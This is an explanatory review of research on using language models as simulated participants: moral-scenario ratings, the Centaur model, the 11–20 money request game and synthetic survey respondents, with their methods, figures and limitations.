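In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 rate the morality of 464 short scenarios from five published papers, including yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. For one of the five sets, the researchers could separate the human raters by gender and age, and the correlation was above 0.93 in every group.

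*How are those AI participants doing anyway?* describes each prompt as containing an instruction, four examples with ratings and a new scenario. Dillion and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the opening words of the scenarios and looked at how it completed them, to check that it had not memorised them.

Kurt Gray, a co-author of the paper, at first thought that experiments would be off limits for a language model, according to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023). The paper is more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest. It calls the result "just one anecdote" and says that models will probably never fully replace human participants, though they could help researchers try out ideas and questions. It also lists disagreements between GPT-3.5 and people. Unlike people, GPT-3.5 did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing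 enemies in war more harshly than people did.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) rewrote 30 of these scenarios with similar wording but different meanings. They recruited people in the United States, 374 of whom passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original items or the reworded ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The researchers warned participants that some behaviour might seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors.

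Four models answered every query ten times: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini (a small model from the GPT-4 generation), Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, which is Llama 3.1 70B further trained on human choices. All four received the same instructions, followed by some rated examples. The table shows four of the items, all of which begin with "Person X".

| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
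| worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | worked on a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| took a shortcut on the course during the marathon in order to win | ran on the course during the marathon in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him | cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
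| is setting a series of traps to kill stray cats in his neighborhood | is setting a series of traps to kill rats in his neighborhood | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini changed its rating when the wording changed from cats to rats, but it still rated the traps as unethical. Across the 30 items, people's average rating changed sign eight times, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

| | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average shift in points |
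|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The near-perfect correlations on the original items are less impressive than they look, because people rate every item as either clearly good or clearly bad. Their average ratings lie between 2.4 and 3.4 for the 16 good acts and between −3.5 and −1.9 for the 14 bad ones. A program that rated every good act 3 and every bad act −3 would correlate with people at 0.99, as GPT-4o-mini does. The full set of 464 scenarios may be more varied, but the split between good and bad acts probably accounts for much of Dillion and colleagues' 0.95 correlation too.

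GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded items correlated with people's ratings of them at 0.53. People's ratings of the original items predicted people's ratings of the reworded items about equally well, at 0.54. A researcher could therefore have predicted how people would judge the reworded items about as well from the old results as by asking GPT-4o-mini.

Even a good model's correlation would be expected to fall somewhat, because people's average ratings for the reworded items lie much closer together, with a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 2.9. Errors of the same size therefore reduce the correlation more. The average shift doesn't have this problem, and it also shows that the two GPT models changed their ratings far less than people did.

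The evidence that Llama and Centaur differ from people is weaker. Their original and reworded ratings correlated more strongly than people's did, but the difference was not statistically significant after Schröder and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.28 for Llama and 0.12 for Centaur). With only 30 items, such a test can easily miss a real difference, and two other results suggest there is one. Both models agreed with people significantly less on the reworded items than on the originals, and separate regression lines for people and each model fitted the ratings better than a shared line.

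### Can the test explain the failure?

Some of the new items are absurd. In one, Person X rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, Person X closes the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. Chat models receive many typing errors, so a model might treat "shave" as a typo for "shame", despite the instructions. But the items about the prisoners and the marathon are ordinary sentences. GPT-4o-mini rated running on the marathon course slightly worse than taking a shortcut, even though runners are supposed to stay on the course.

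Another difference is that the models' prompt included rated examples, which Schröder and colleagues do not mention showing to people. If most of these examples were plainly good or plainly bad, they could have pushed the models towards extreme ratings, but they would not explain why the models rated an honest runner at the wrong extreme.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were old or small even in August 2025, and none of the four models reasons at length before it answers. Schröder and colleagues also say they used the same GPT-3.5 model as Dillion and colleagues, but they used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the earlier study used text-davinci-003.

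### A model trained on ten million human choices

Schröder and colleagues included Centaur because its developers make a much bolder claim than Dillion and colleagues did. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025), they write that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions, what one participant saw, and what that participant chose on every trial. Training left Llama's own parameters unchanged and adjusted a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. It penalised only errors in predicting the participants' choices, so Centaur learned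 to continue a person's behaviour rather than to write instructions.

The measure of success is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower averages are better. On participants whose data the developers had held back, Centaur averaged 0.44 and Llama 0.58, equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64% and 56% respectively. Specialised psychological models, each built for one kind of task, averaged 0.56.

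Binz and colleagues then tried experiments that differed more and more from the training data.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three options in a gambling task instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

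Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including one on moral decisions. When it played a whole gambling task, with its own choices fed back into the prompt, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points compared with 52.8).

This is good evidence of generalisation, but mostly of a different ability from the one Schröder and colleagues tested. The magic carpet version changes the words of a task but keeps its structure, so a model passes by treating it like the original, whereas the reworded moral scenarios keep most of the words but change what happened. In most of the Nature tests, Centaur was also given a participant's earlier choices, but for the moral ratings it had only the scenario and a few examples. On those ratings it did about the same as plain Llama, so training on ten million choices had made little difference.

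### What Centaur's predictions depend on

People tend to repeat their choices, so a model might predict their next choice from their earlier ones without using the rest of the experiment. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. With the instructions deleted, Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With everything deleted except the choices, it did better on two. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices better than the specialised models did. They conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

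The last test is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. The transcript still showed a participant choosing letters other than J, and a good predictor would infer that this person was ignoring the instruction to choose J. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it was using some of the removed text.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, extended the test to 27 experiments. They did not use Centaur, but trained smaller models on the same data, and removed parts of the prompt from eight of them. They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived:

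R = (ln k − score with the changed prompt) / (ln k − score with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing evenly among them. With two options, ln k is about 0.69. If a model scores 0.45 with the full prompt and 0.49 without the instructions, R is (ln 2 − 0.49)/(ln 2 − 0.45), or about 0.84.

| Prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
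| Details of what participants saw and earned replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices | −0.26 |

A negative R means that the model did worse than guessing. Removing the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing the details of each trial ruined the predictions. So these smaller models, at least, could not predict well from earlier choices alone. The result makes it unlikely that Centaur ignores content, but it doesn't settle the question about the prisoners, because a model can depend heavily on what a trial describes and still give too little weight to the word "rightfully".

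All 14 of Oh and Gobet's trained models beat the best untrained one on experiments of the kinds in Psych-101, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside it. Centaur's developers report a better result for the larger model in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). Its training improved predictions on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The findings are compatible, because a model can improve on its own starting point and still do worse than a stronger untrained model.

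Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing about the mind, however well it predicts behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that it matches human outputs without the constraints that theories of human learning impose. Critics in Science (2025) pointed out that it could recall far more digits and respond far faster than people can. For simulated participants, these last faults matter more than the missing theory, because a researcher piloting a memory experiment needs participants who forget as people do.

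The developers have answered some of this. Marcel Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur predicted human players better than artificial ones, which suggested that it had captured something important about human cognition. In that test, it correctly predicted 64% of the human responses and 35% of the artificial ones. The developers also concede in their Nature paper that the model has yet to be turned into a theory, and they give an example of how to start. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory of decision-making did not, then revised the theory to cover them. The revised theory fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The developers had not replied to questions about Liu and Ding's critique when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

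### Wording or meaning

Schröder and colleagues explain their results by arguing that language models learn from sequences of tokens, and so should be expected to treat similar sequences similarly, whether or not their meanings are similar. They cite earlier work that fits this pattern, in which models were given a story about what a character believes is inside a container and ignored a statement that the container was transparent.

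The argument shows that nothing guarantees human-like answers to new scenarios, but not that models must fail on them. It never defines how similar two sequences are to a model, which is different from how many words they share, and training can teach a model that a one-word change matters a great deal. A limit that applies to all four models also does not easily explain why Llama's ratings moved almost three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's. Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible method of learning from observations can produce a model that responds like people to every possible input. The proof does not establish how often a model fails or on which questions.

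If models follow wording rather than meaning, their answers should also change when many words change but the meaning stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote the posts, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged who was at fault.

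Small edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Retelling the whole story from another point of view changed 24.3%, although two reviewers who checked 100 of the rewritten posts found that all of them kept the original conflict. When the models judged each unchanged post three times, their verdicts differed at least once for 8.3% of posts. That rate is slightly too high a baseline for the small edits, because the models judged each edited post only once. By a rough calculation, a single rerun of an unchanged post would differ from the earlier majority verdict 3% to 6% of the time.

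The results so far fit the argument, since changing a few words had little effect and changing many had more, but other results from the same study do not. When a post about a girlfriend's caffeine habit ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four models switched to blaming the narrator. Across all posts, such self-justification made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, as if they had taken it as a sign of guilt. This is a response to what the sentence implies, whether or not the inference is sound. A retold story may also carry different implications, and the study did not include human judgements of the new versions, so it is unclear how many of the 24.3% were errors.

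*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026), a medical study, gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had a harmful habit such as heavy drinking. On average, models and people rated that patient's responsibility for the habit almost identically, at 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. The study also varied whether the patient had known about the health risks, which changed the text only slightly. When the patient had no access to the information, models lowered their responsibility ratings more than people did. This contradicts the idea that models generally react too little.

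Whether a model responds to a changed meaning may therefore depend on how familiar the change is. Medical ethicists have written a great deal about patients who were not informed of a risk, while a campaign to free the rightfully convicted is an unusual variation on a familiar good cause. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models as well as different stories.

### Whether newer models are better stand-ins

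The models of late 2026 reason far better than GPT-4o-mini, so they may not show the small shifts that Schröder and colleagues measured in it. But reasoning does not by itself make moral verdicts stable or human-like. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and 19.4% of the models' verdicts changed when the researchers asked for them in a different way. In the kidney study, most people gave the organ to the patient without the harmful habit, while the models tended to opt for random selection. Longer reasoning brought most model families' judgements of responsibility closer to people's, but if anything moved their allocation decisions further away.

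The 2026 paper by Centaur's developers suggests a broader reason for caution. It compares base models with their post-trained versions on a new collection of experiments with 208,021 participants. Post-training made models worse at predicting what people did, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the decline for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. Post-training rewards correct answers, which people often don't give. A newer chat model could therefore respond properly to "rightfully" and still predict poorly how people would rate the campaign.

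Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human answers for every new use. They cite an objection that Harding and colleagues made in reply to Dillion and colleagues: a researcher who has to collect human data for the check might as well use that data instead of the model's answers. The objection is strongest when the check needs as many people as the experiment would, and weaker if a small human sample can correct a large simulated one.

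Retesting current models on the 30 items would take little effort, but a good score would now be hard to interpret. Schröder and colleagues published every item with people's average ratings, so newer models may have been trained on the answers. A better test would use new scenarios, some with a few words changed to alter the meaning and others with many words changed but the same meaning, and would ask people to judge both kinds as well.

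## A money game played by people and by models

The studies of moral ratings mostly compared averages, which hide how much people differ. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduced a game that makes those differences easy to see. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Each player receives the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more.

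### The equilibrium and what people choose

No single number works every time. If both players always ask for 17, either could switch to 16 and receive 36. The undercutting can continue down to 11, and the best reply to 11 is 20, which starts the cycle again. The equilibrium is therefore a set of probabilities that neither player can gain by changing alone.

Asking for 20 always pays exactly 20. Any lower number s pays

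s + 20 · p(s + 1)

on average, where p(s + 1) is the probability that the other player asks for one more. A player will mix several numbers only if they all pay the same, so each number in use must also pay 20. For 19, this means 19 + 20 · p(20) = 20, so p(20) is 5%. The same step for 18 gives p(19) = 10%, and further steps give 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. These add up to 75%, which leaves 25% for 15. Asking for 14 would then pay only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19, so nobody should go that low.

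Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students in Tel Aviv play for real money. Other students played two variants, and the last two columns of the table give their choices.

| Request | Equilibrium, basic game | Students, basic game | Students, cycle version | Students, costless version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
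| 17 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 3% | 8% |

Level-k reasoning explains the students' choices better than the equilibrium does. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and asks for 20, the largest certain sum. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, a level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on. The level is the number of steps by which a player tries to outthink the other. When the students explained their choices, nearly all who had asked for 17, 18 or 19 described such steps, while those who had asked for lower numbers often said they had guessed. Asking for 17, the level-3 choice, earned 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels on average against these students, more than any other number.

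In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same because nobody asks for 11 in it, but 20 becomes a more obvious starting point, and many more students asked for 19. In the costless version, every number below 20 guarantees 17 shekels, so undercutting further costs nothing extra. The students still rarely went beyond three steps.

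A player's request is an imperfect measure of their depth of reasoning. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) found that players classified as level-0 chose 20 only 39% of the time in another variant, the Extreme 11–20 game.

### Eight models in place of the students

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024, later published in the journal PNAS) gave the rules to eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each model played 1,000 times at a temperature of 0.5, in a new conversation each time. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time. The other advanced models mostly chose 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5's requests covered the whole range and averaged 15.5.

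To compare whole distributions, Gao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the shares of people and of model runs that chose each number, and m is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap. The eight models scored between 0.39 and 0.56, and all differed significantly from the students. By the same formula, a program that picked each of the ten numbers with equal probability would score about 0.14, so every model resembled the students less than random choice would. A program that played the equilibrium would score about 0.17.

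| Divergence from the students | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only, in English | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Rules in Chinese | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Rules in Spanish | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Rules in German | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Told to be a rational player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Told to be a human player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Given the original paper to consult | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned on the students' choices | 0.01 (GPT-4o) | 0.03 |

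GPT-4's requests were 19 in English but almost always 20 in Chinese. GPT-3.5's requests averaged 15.5 in English and 18.1 in German, but the German prompt ended with a question about how much money the player wanted, which may have encouraged higher requests. Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a human player made its answers less varied and less human.

GPT-4 kept asking for 19 when Gao and colleagues tried the two variants. Its answer changed with the language of the rules but not with the rules themselves, so it failed both halves of consistency. Gao and colleagues write that people's choices did not change significantly in the costless version either, but in Arad and Rubinstein's data, the share choosing 19 rose from 12% to 40%. GPT-4's answer looks more human in both variants only because more students chose 19 in them.

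Results also changed over time. Claude 3 Sonnet almost always asked for 20 in April 2024 and 19 in October 2024, so a researcher would have classified it first as a level-0 player and later as a level-1 player.

Some models misread the rules. Claude 3 Opus sometimes explained its request for 20 by claiming that 20 would earn the bonus if the other player asked for 19. This reverses the rule in the prompt, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. The error may not have caused the choice, however, since a model's explanation need not match the process that produced its answer.

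### Personas, examples and fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues also collected choices from 143 Americans and gave the models personas with those people's age, income, religion and other characteristics, but the models' answers became no more varied. Asking the models to think step by step, or telling them the task was important to the user's career, rarely helped either.

Examples had a stronger effect, but the models largely copied them. When the prompt contained three worked answers of 18, 19 and 20, the models' requests tended to cluster in that range, and worked answers of 11, 12 and 13 lowered the requests. When GPT-4 could consult Arad and Rubinstein's paper, its divergence was 0.13, about the same as random choice, even though the paper includes the students' choices.

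Only fine-tuning came close to the students' choices. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 108 records that matched those choices, with reasons reconstructed from the paper. The distribution of the model's choices was then statistically indistinguishable from the students' (p = 0.34). But they tested the model on its training data, so the result doesn't establish how it would play another game. Centaur, which was trained on a much broader set of human choices, scored 0.20.

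### Why a matching average is not enough

The students asked for 17.1 shekels on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. GPT-3.5's requests in Chinese averaged 17.5, with a standard deviation of 1.7. But the model chose the individual numbers in very different proportions from the students, which gave a divergence of 0.38. A researcher who compared only the averages and standard deviations might miss this difference and accept the model as a stand-in.

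In this game, the best strategy depends on the share of players who request each amount. Someone who relied on GPT-4 to predict the students' requests would expect everyone to ask for 19, so they would ask for 18 and expect to receive 38 shekels. Against the actual students, asking for 18 earned an average of 20.4 shekels.

Raising the temperature can make a model's choices more varied without producing different kinds of player. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes and found that temperature affected how widely choices spread, but no setting reproduced the strategic process behind people's choices. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how many tokens to put in a common pot, and each token returns 0.4 tokens to every player. People typically start by giving about half of their tokens and give less in later rounds,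 but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Qwen 2.5 is an old family, so newer models may behave differently.

### Reasoning or recall

A model could match human choices by remembering a published experiment, so Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to state the rules of the 11–20 game. Nearly every attempt failed, though a model that can't state the rules may still have learned something from the paper. The models stated the rules of the better-known beauty contest correctly 75% to 100% of the time. In that game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, and familiarity may explain some of that success.

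Changing the numbers is a stronger test because it makes a remembered answer wrong. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026), players asked for 50 to 70 and got a bonus of 24 for asking for two less than the opponent, or 8 for asking for one less. The best reply to 70 is then 68, which pays 92, while the familiar answer of one less, 69, pays 77.

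When told how deeply the opponent reasoned, from level 0 to level 9, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B gave exactly the right reply in 88% to 91% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 49%, but was within one step in 99%. Its errors came from taking too few steps rather than from miscalculating. These models were clearly working out answers to an altered game, but that doesn't make them human-like, since people seldom take more than three steps. A model that reasons like a person should also stop after about as many steps as people do, and change its choices under the same conditions.

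### Experiments that models did reproduce

The best evidence in favour of simulated participants comes from Manning and Horton's *General Social Agents* (2025). Consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings, GPT-4o without special instructions asked for 19 in 87% of runs. Manning and Horton then wrote ten personas, most of which described how many steps a player thinks ahead, and calculated the mixture that best fitted the students' choices. About 47% of the simulated players varied between levels 1 and 3, and another 34% between levels 0 and 5.

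Manning and Horton measured the distance from human choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. The mixture reduced it from 2.7 to 0.3. More importantly, the mixture also worked in the two variants, which they had not used to choose it.

| Distance from the students | Basic game | Cycle version | Costless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a persona | 2.7 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
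| Mixture of reasoning levels | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

For comparison, they built a second set of players, each with a fixed instruction such as "You always pick 17". The right mixture of these players reproduced people's choices in the basic game perfectly, but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants because the players could not adapt to the new rules. A mixture of historical figures, nearly all of them Julius Caesar, barely improved on GPT-4o even in the basic game.

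In a larger test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 games with different ranges, bonuses and rules, and had people play a random sample of about 1,500. On average, the mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times the probability that the equilibrium did, and only 1.22 times the probability they would have if every option were equally likely. These ratios imply that treating every option as equally likely predicted people's choices better than plain GPT-4o did, as in the calculation for Gao and colleagues' models. Manning and Horton both have a financial interest in a company that makes software for such simulations, but they registered their analysis plan before collecting the human data.

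This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' failure to get human-like answers from demographic personas. Manning and Horton's personas varied in how far ahead they thought, which age and religion do little to predict. The method still needs human data to set the mixture of personas, but choices from fewer than 200 people were enough to improve predictions for many new games.

Models have also reproduced human behaviour in games about sharing. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. People typically give away 20% to 30%, although keeping everything pays more. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, cite work by Mei and colleagues in which models' choices in this and several other games were statistically indistinguishable from people's. But these games are famous, so recall may have helped. One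 model's success also doesn't mean that others will match people. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Teo reports that cooperation varied by a factor of 48 among the 25 models tested.

The "11-20" game in that study isn't a replication of Arad and Rubinstein's. Both players receive what they request if the two requests add up to 20 or less, but two requests of at least 11 always add up to more than 20.

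### Reasoning models

Training models to reason at length has not made them play consistently like people. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Kader and Lee had three reasoning models play the original money game 100 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned at least as deeply as the students. OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly made level-0, level-1 or apparently random requests, although both had correctly answered questions about the rules. Some of the "random" requests may have been sound, because Kader and Lee classified every request of 15 or less as random, and a player in equilibrium requests 15 a quarter of the time.

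In the beauty contest, o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned more steps ahead than people did. Teo cites a 2025 experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 and people about 37. The same kind of model can therefore reason too few steps ahead in one game and too many in another, so a researcher can't correct for the difference by adding or subtracting a fixed number of steps.

Zhang and Sarkar's results suggest that the models of 2026 can calculate many more steps than the game requires. They don't show how many steps those models would take if they weren't told the opponent's level, or whether their choices would vary across repeated runs as the students' did. As with the moral scenarios, a new test would need unpublished material and new human answers. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) takes a similar approach,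 building profiles from people's choices in 596 versions of the game and testing predictions on 884 others. Since almost everyone in its data made only one request, the profiles describe types of choice rather than individual people.

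## Simulated populations in opinion surveys

An opinion survey demands more of simulated participants than the money game does, because pollsters want to know how many people hold each view, how far groups disagree, and which views go together. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (Cummins, 2025) reports that companies including Ipsos and Qualtrics already market synthetic respondents. Models often come close to the overall averages, but they tend to distort the differences between people, and a small change of method can produce a simulated population with different opinions.

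### Voters built from real backstories

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* and called it "silicon sampling". They used GPT-3, a base model whose training text ended in 2019. For each person in several large American surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as age, race, ideology and party. GPT-3 then continued the text. To predict a vote, they ended the backstory with "In 2016, I voted for" and compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the two candidates' names.

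The backstories correct for a bias in the training text. People who write online are not a cross-section of the electorate, so without a backstory GPT-3 reflects the wrong mix of people. With backstories, the predicted share of the vote is

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The model supplies the probability of each answer given a backstory, and the survey supplies the share of people with each backstory. If the model gives Republicans a 90% chance of voting for a candidate and Democrats a 10% chance, the candidate gets 46% in a sample of 45 Republicans and 55 Democrats, regardless of who wrote the training text. The method works only if the model's probabilities for each backstory are right.

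Argyle and colleagues call this property algorithmic fidelity and propose four criteria for it. They set no numerical thresholds but ask for repeated support from different data and groups. In one of their tests, 2,873 people judged lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, without knowing whether a person or GPT-3 had written each list.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from GPT-3 |
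|---|---|---|
| Social science Turing test | Readers can't tell the model's answers from people's | Readers took 61.7% of human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be human |
| Backward continuity | Readers can infer the backstory from the answer | Readers guessed the writer's party from 60.1% of human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's |
| Forward continuity | The answer follows naturally from the backstory | GPT-3's votes usually suited the voter described |
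| Pattern correspondence | Views, backgrounds and behaviour go together as they do in human data | Associations between survey items differed from the human ones by 0.026 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The last figure makes the difference look smaller than it is because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. When Cummins recalculated it without the cancelling, the average difference was 0.05. The pattern of associations correlated with the human pattern at 0.72.

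The votes matched well overall, but the match depended heavily on party.

| Simulated and real votes that agree | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Each backstory included the person's party, so GPT-3 could predict most partisans' votes correctly by choosing that party's candidate. It did little better than chance for independents, whose votes pollsters most need help predicting. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents especially hard to predict.

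They describe the errors in the totals as relatively small. For the 2016 election, GPT-3 gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote, compared with 47.7% among the survey's respondents. This put Hillary Clinton ahead by 13.6 points instead of 4.6, which would be a serious error for an election poll.

### Close averages, too little variety

In a 2024 paper, Bisbee and colleagues repeated the exercise with a chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The personas matched 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. The model rated feelings towards 16 groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), 30 times for each persona. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) cites the paper as evidence that simulated samples vary too little.

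Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient standard because people's ratings vary widely. The simulated averages also put the groups in nearly the right order. Within subgroups, some averages were off by 10 to 20 points. For instance, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

The simulated answers also varied too little. One common measure of political hostility is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Its standard deviation was 31.4 points among people and 16.1 in the simulation, which also exaggerated how much the gap had grown since 2012. A researcher planning a study of that growth from the simulated figures would conclude that 33 people were enough for a 99% chance of detecting it, rather than the roughly 300 needed based on the human figures.

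The simulations were least accurate on relations between variables. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how each characteristic, such as age or income, related to each rating, holding the others constant. In 48% of cases, the simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign. Roughly one in seven of all the estimates would therefore have misled a researcher about the direction of the relationship.

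The results also depended on the prompt and the date it was run. Leaving out a persona's politics greatly increased the errors for political groups, as one would expect. Bisbee and colleagues also ran an identical prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model shortly before the last run. In July, the coldest ratings were warmer than before and the warmest were slightly cooler. A pollster using these answers to track opinion would have mistaken a change in the software for a decline in Americans' hostility.

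### A preference for option A

Survey questions usually come with a list of options, and models can respond to the list rather than the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and, in a later version, Llama 3. They mostly used no personas. They measured each model's "A-bias" by shuffling the options and calculating

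A-bias = P(the model picks the option labelled A) − 1/k

where k is the number of options. An unbiased model would score 0, because each answer is equally likely to carry the letter A. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in the small ones. Reversing the two options in the question about sex could turn GPT-2's imaginary population from mostly male to mostly female.

Averaging over every order of the options removes the ordering bias, but it doesn't recover an opinion. A model that always picks A will give each option an equal share after shuffling. It will look accurate on a question about sex, where the true answer is close to half and half, but will be far off on whether someone gave birth in the past year. After averaging, the base models' answers were close to equal shares on nearly every question. The chat models' answers varied more between questions but were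 still closer to equal shares than to the census. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This can give a false impression of whose opinions a model represents. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues extended the analysis to opinion polls, the models' answers seemed closest to those of whichever groups were most evenly divided. Anyone who simulates a multiple-choice survey should therefore run it with the options in several orders. The result doesn't refute Argyle and colleagues, whose backstories gave GPT-3 far more information.

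Researchers still design studies to keep the order of answer options from affecting the results. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had models answer in their own words, as if in an interview, and used another model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. This removes the effect of option order but introduces sorting errors, since the sorting model agreed only moderately well with a human expert.

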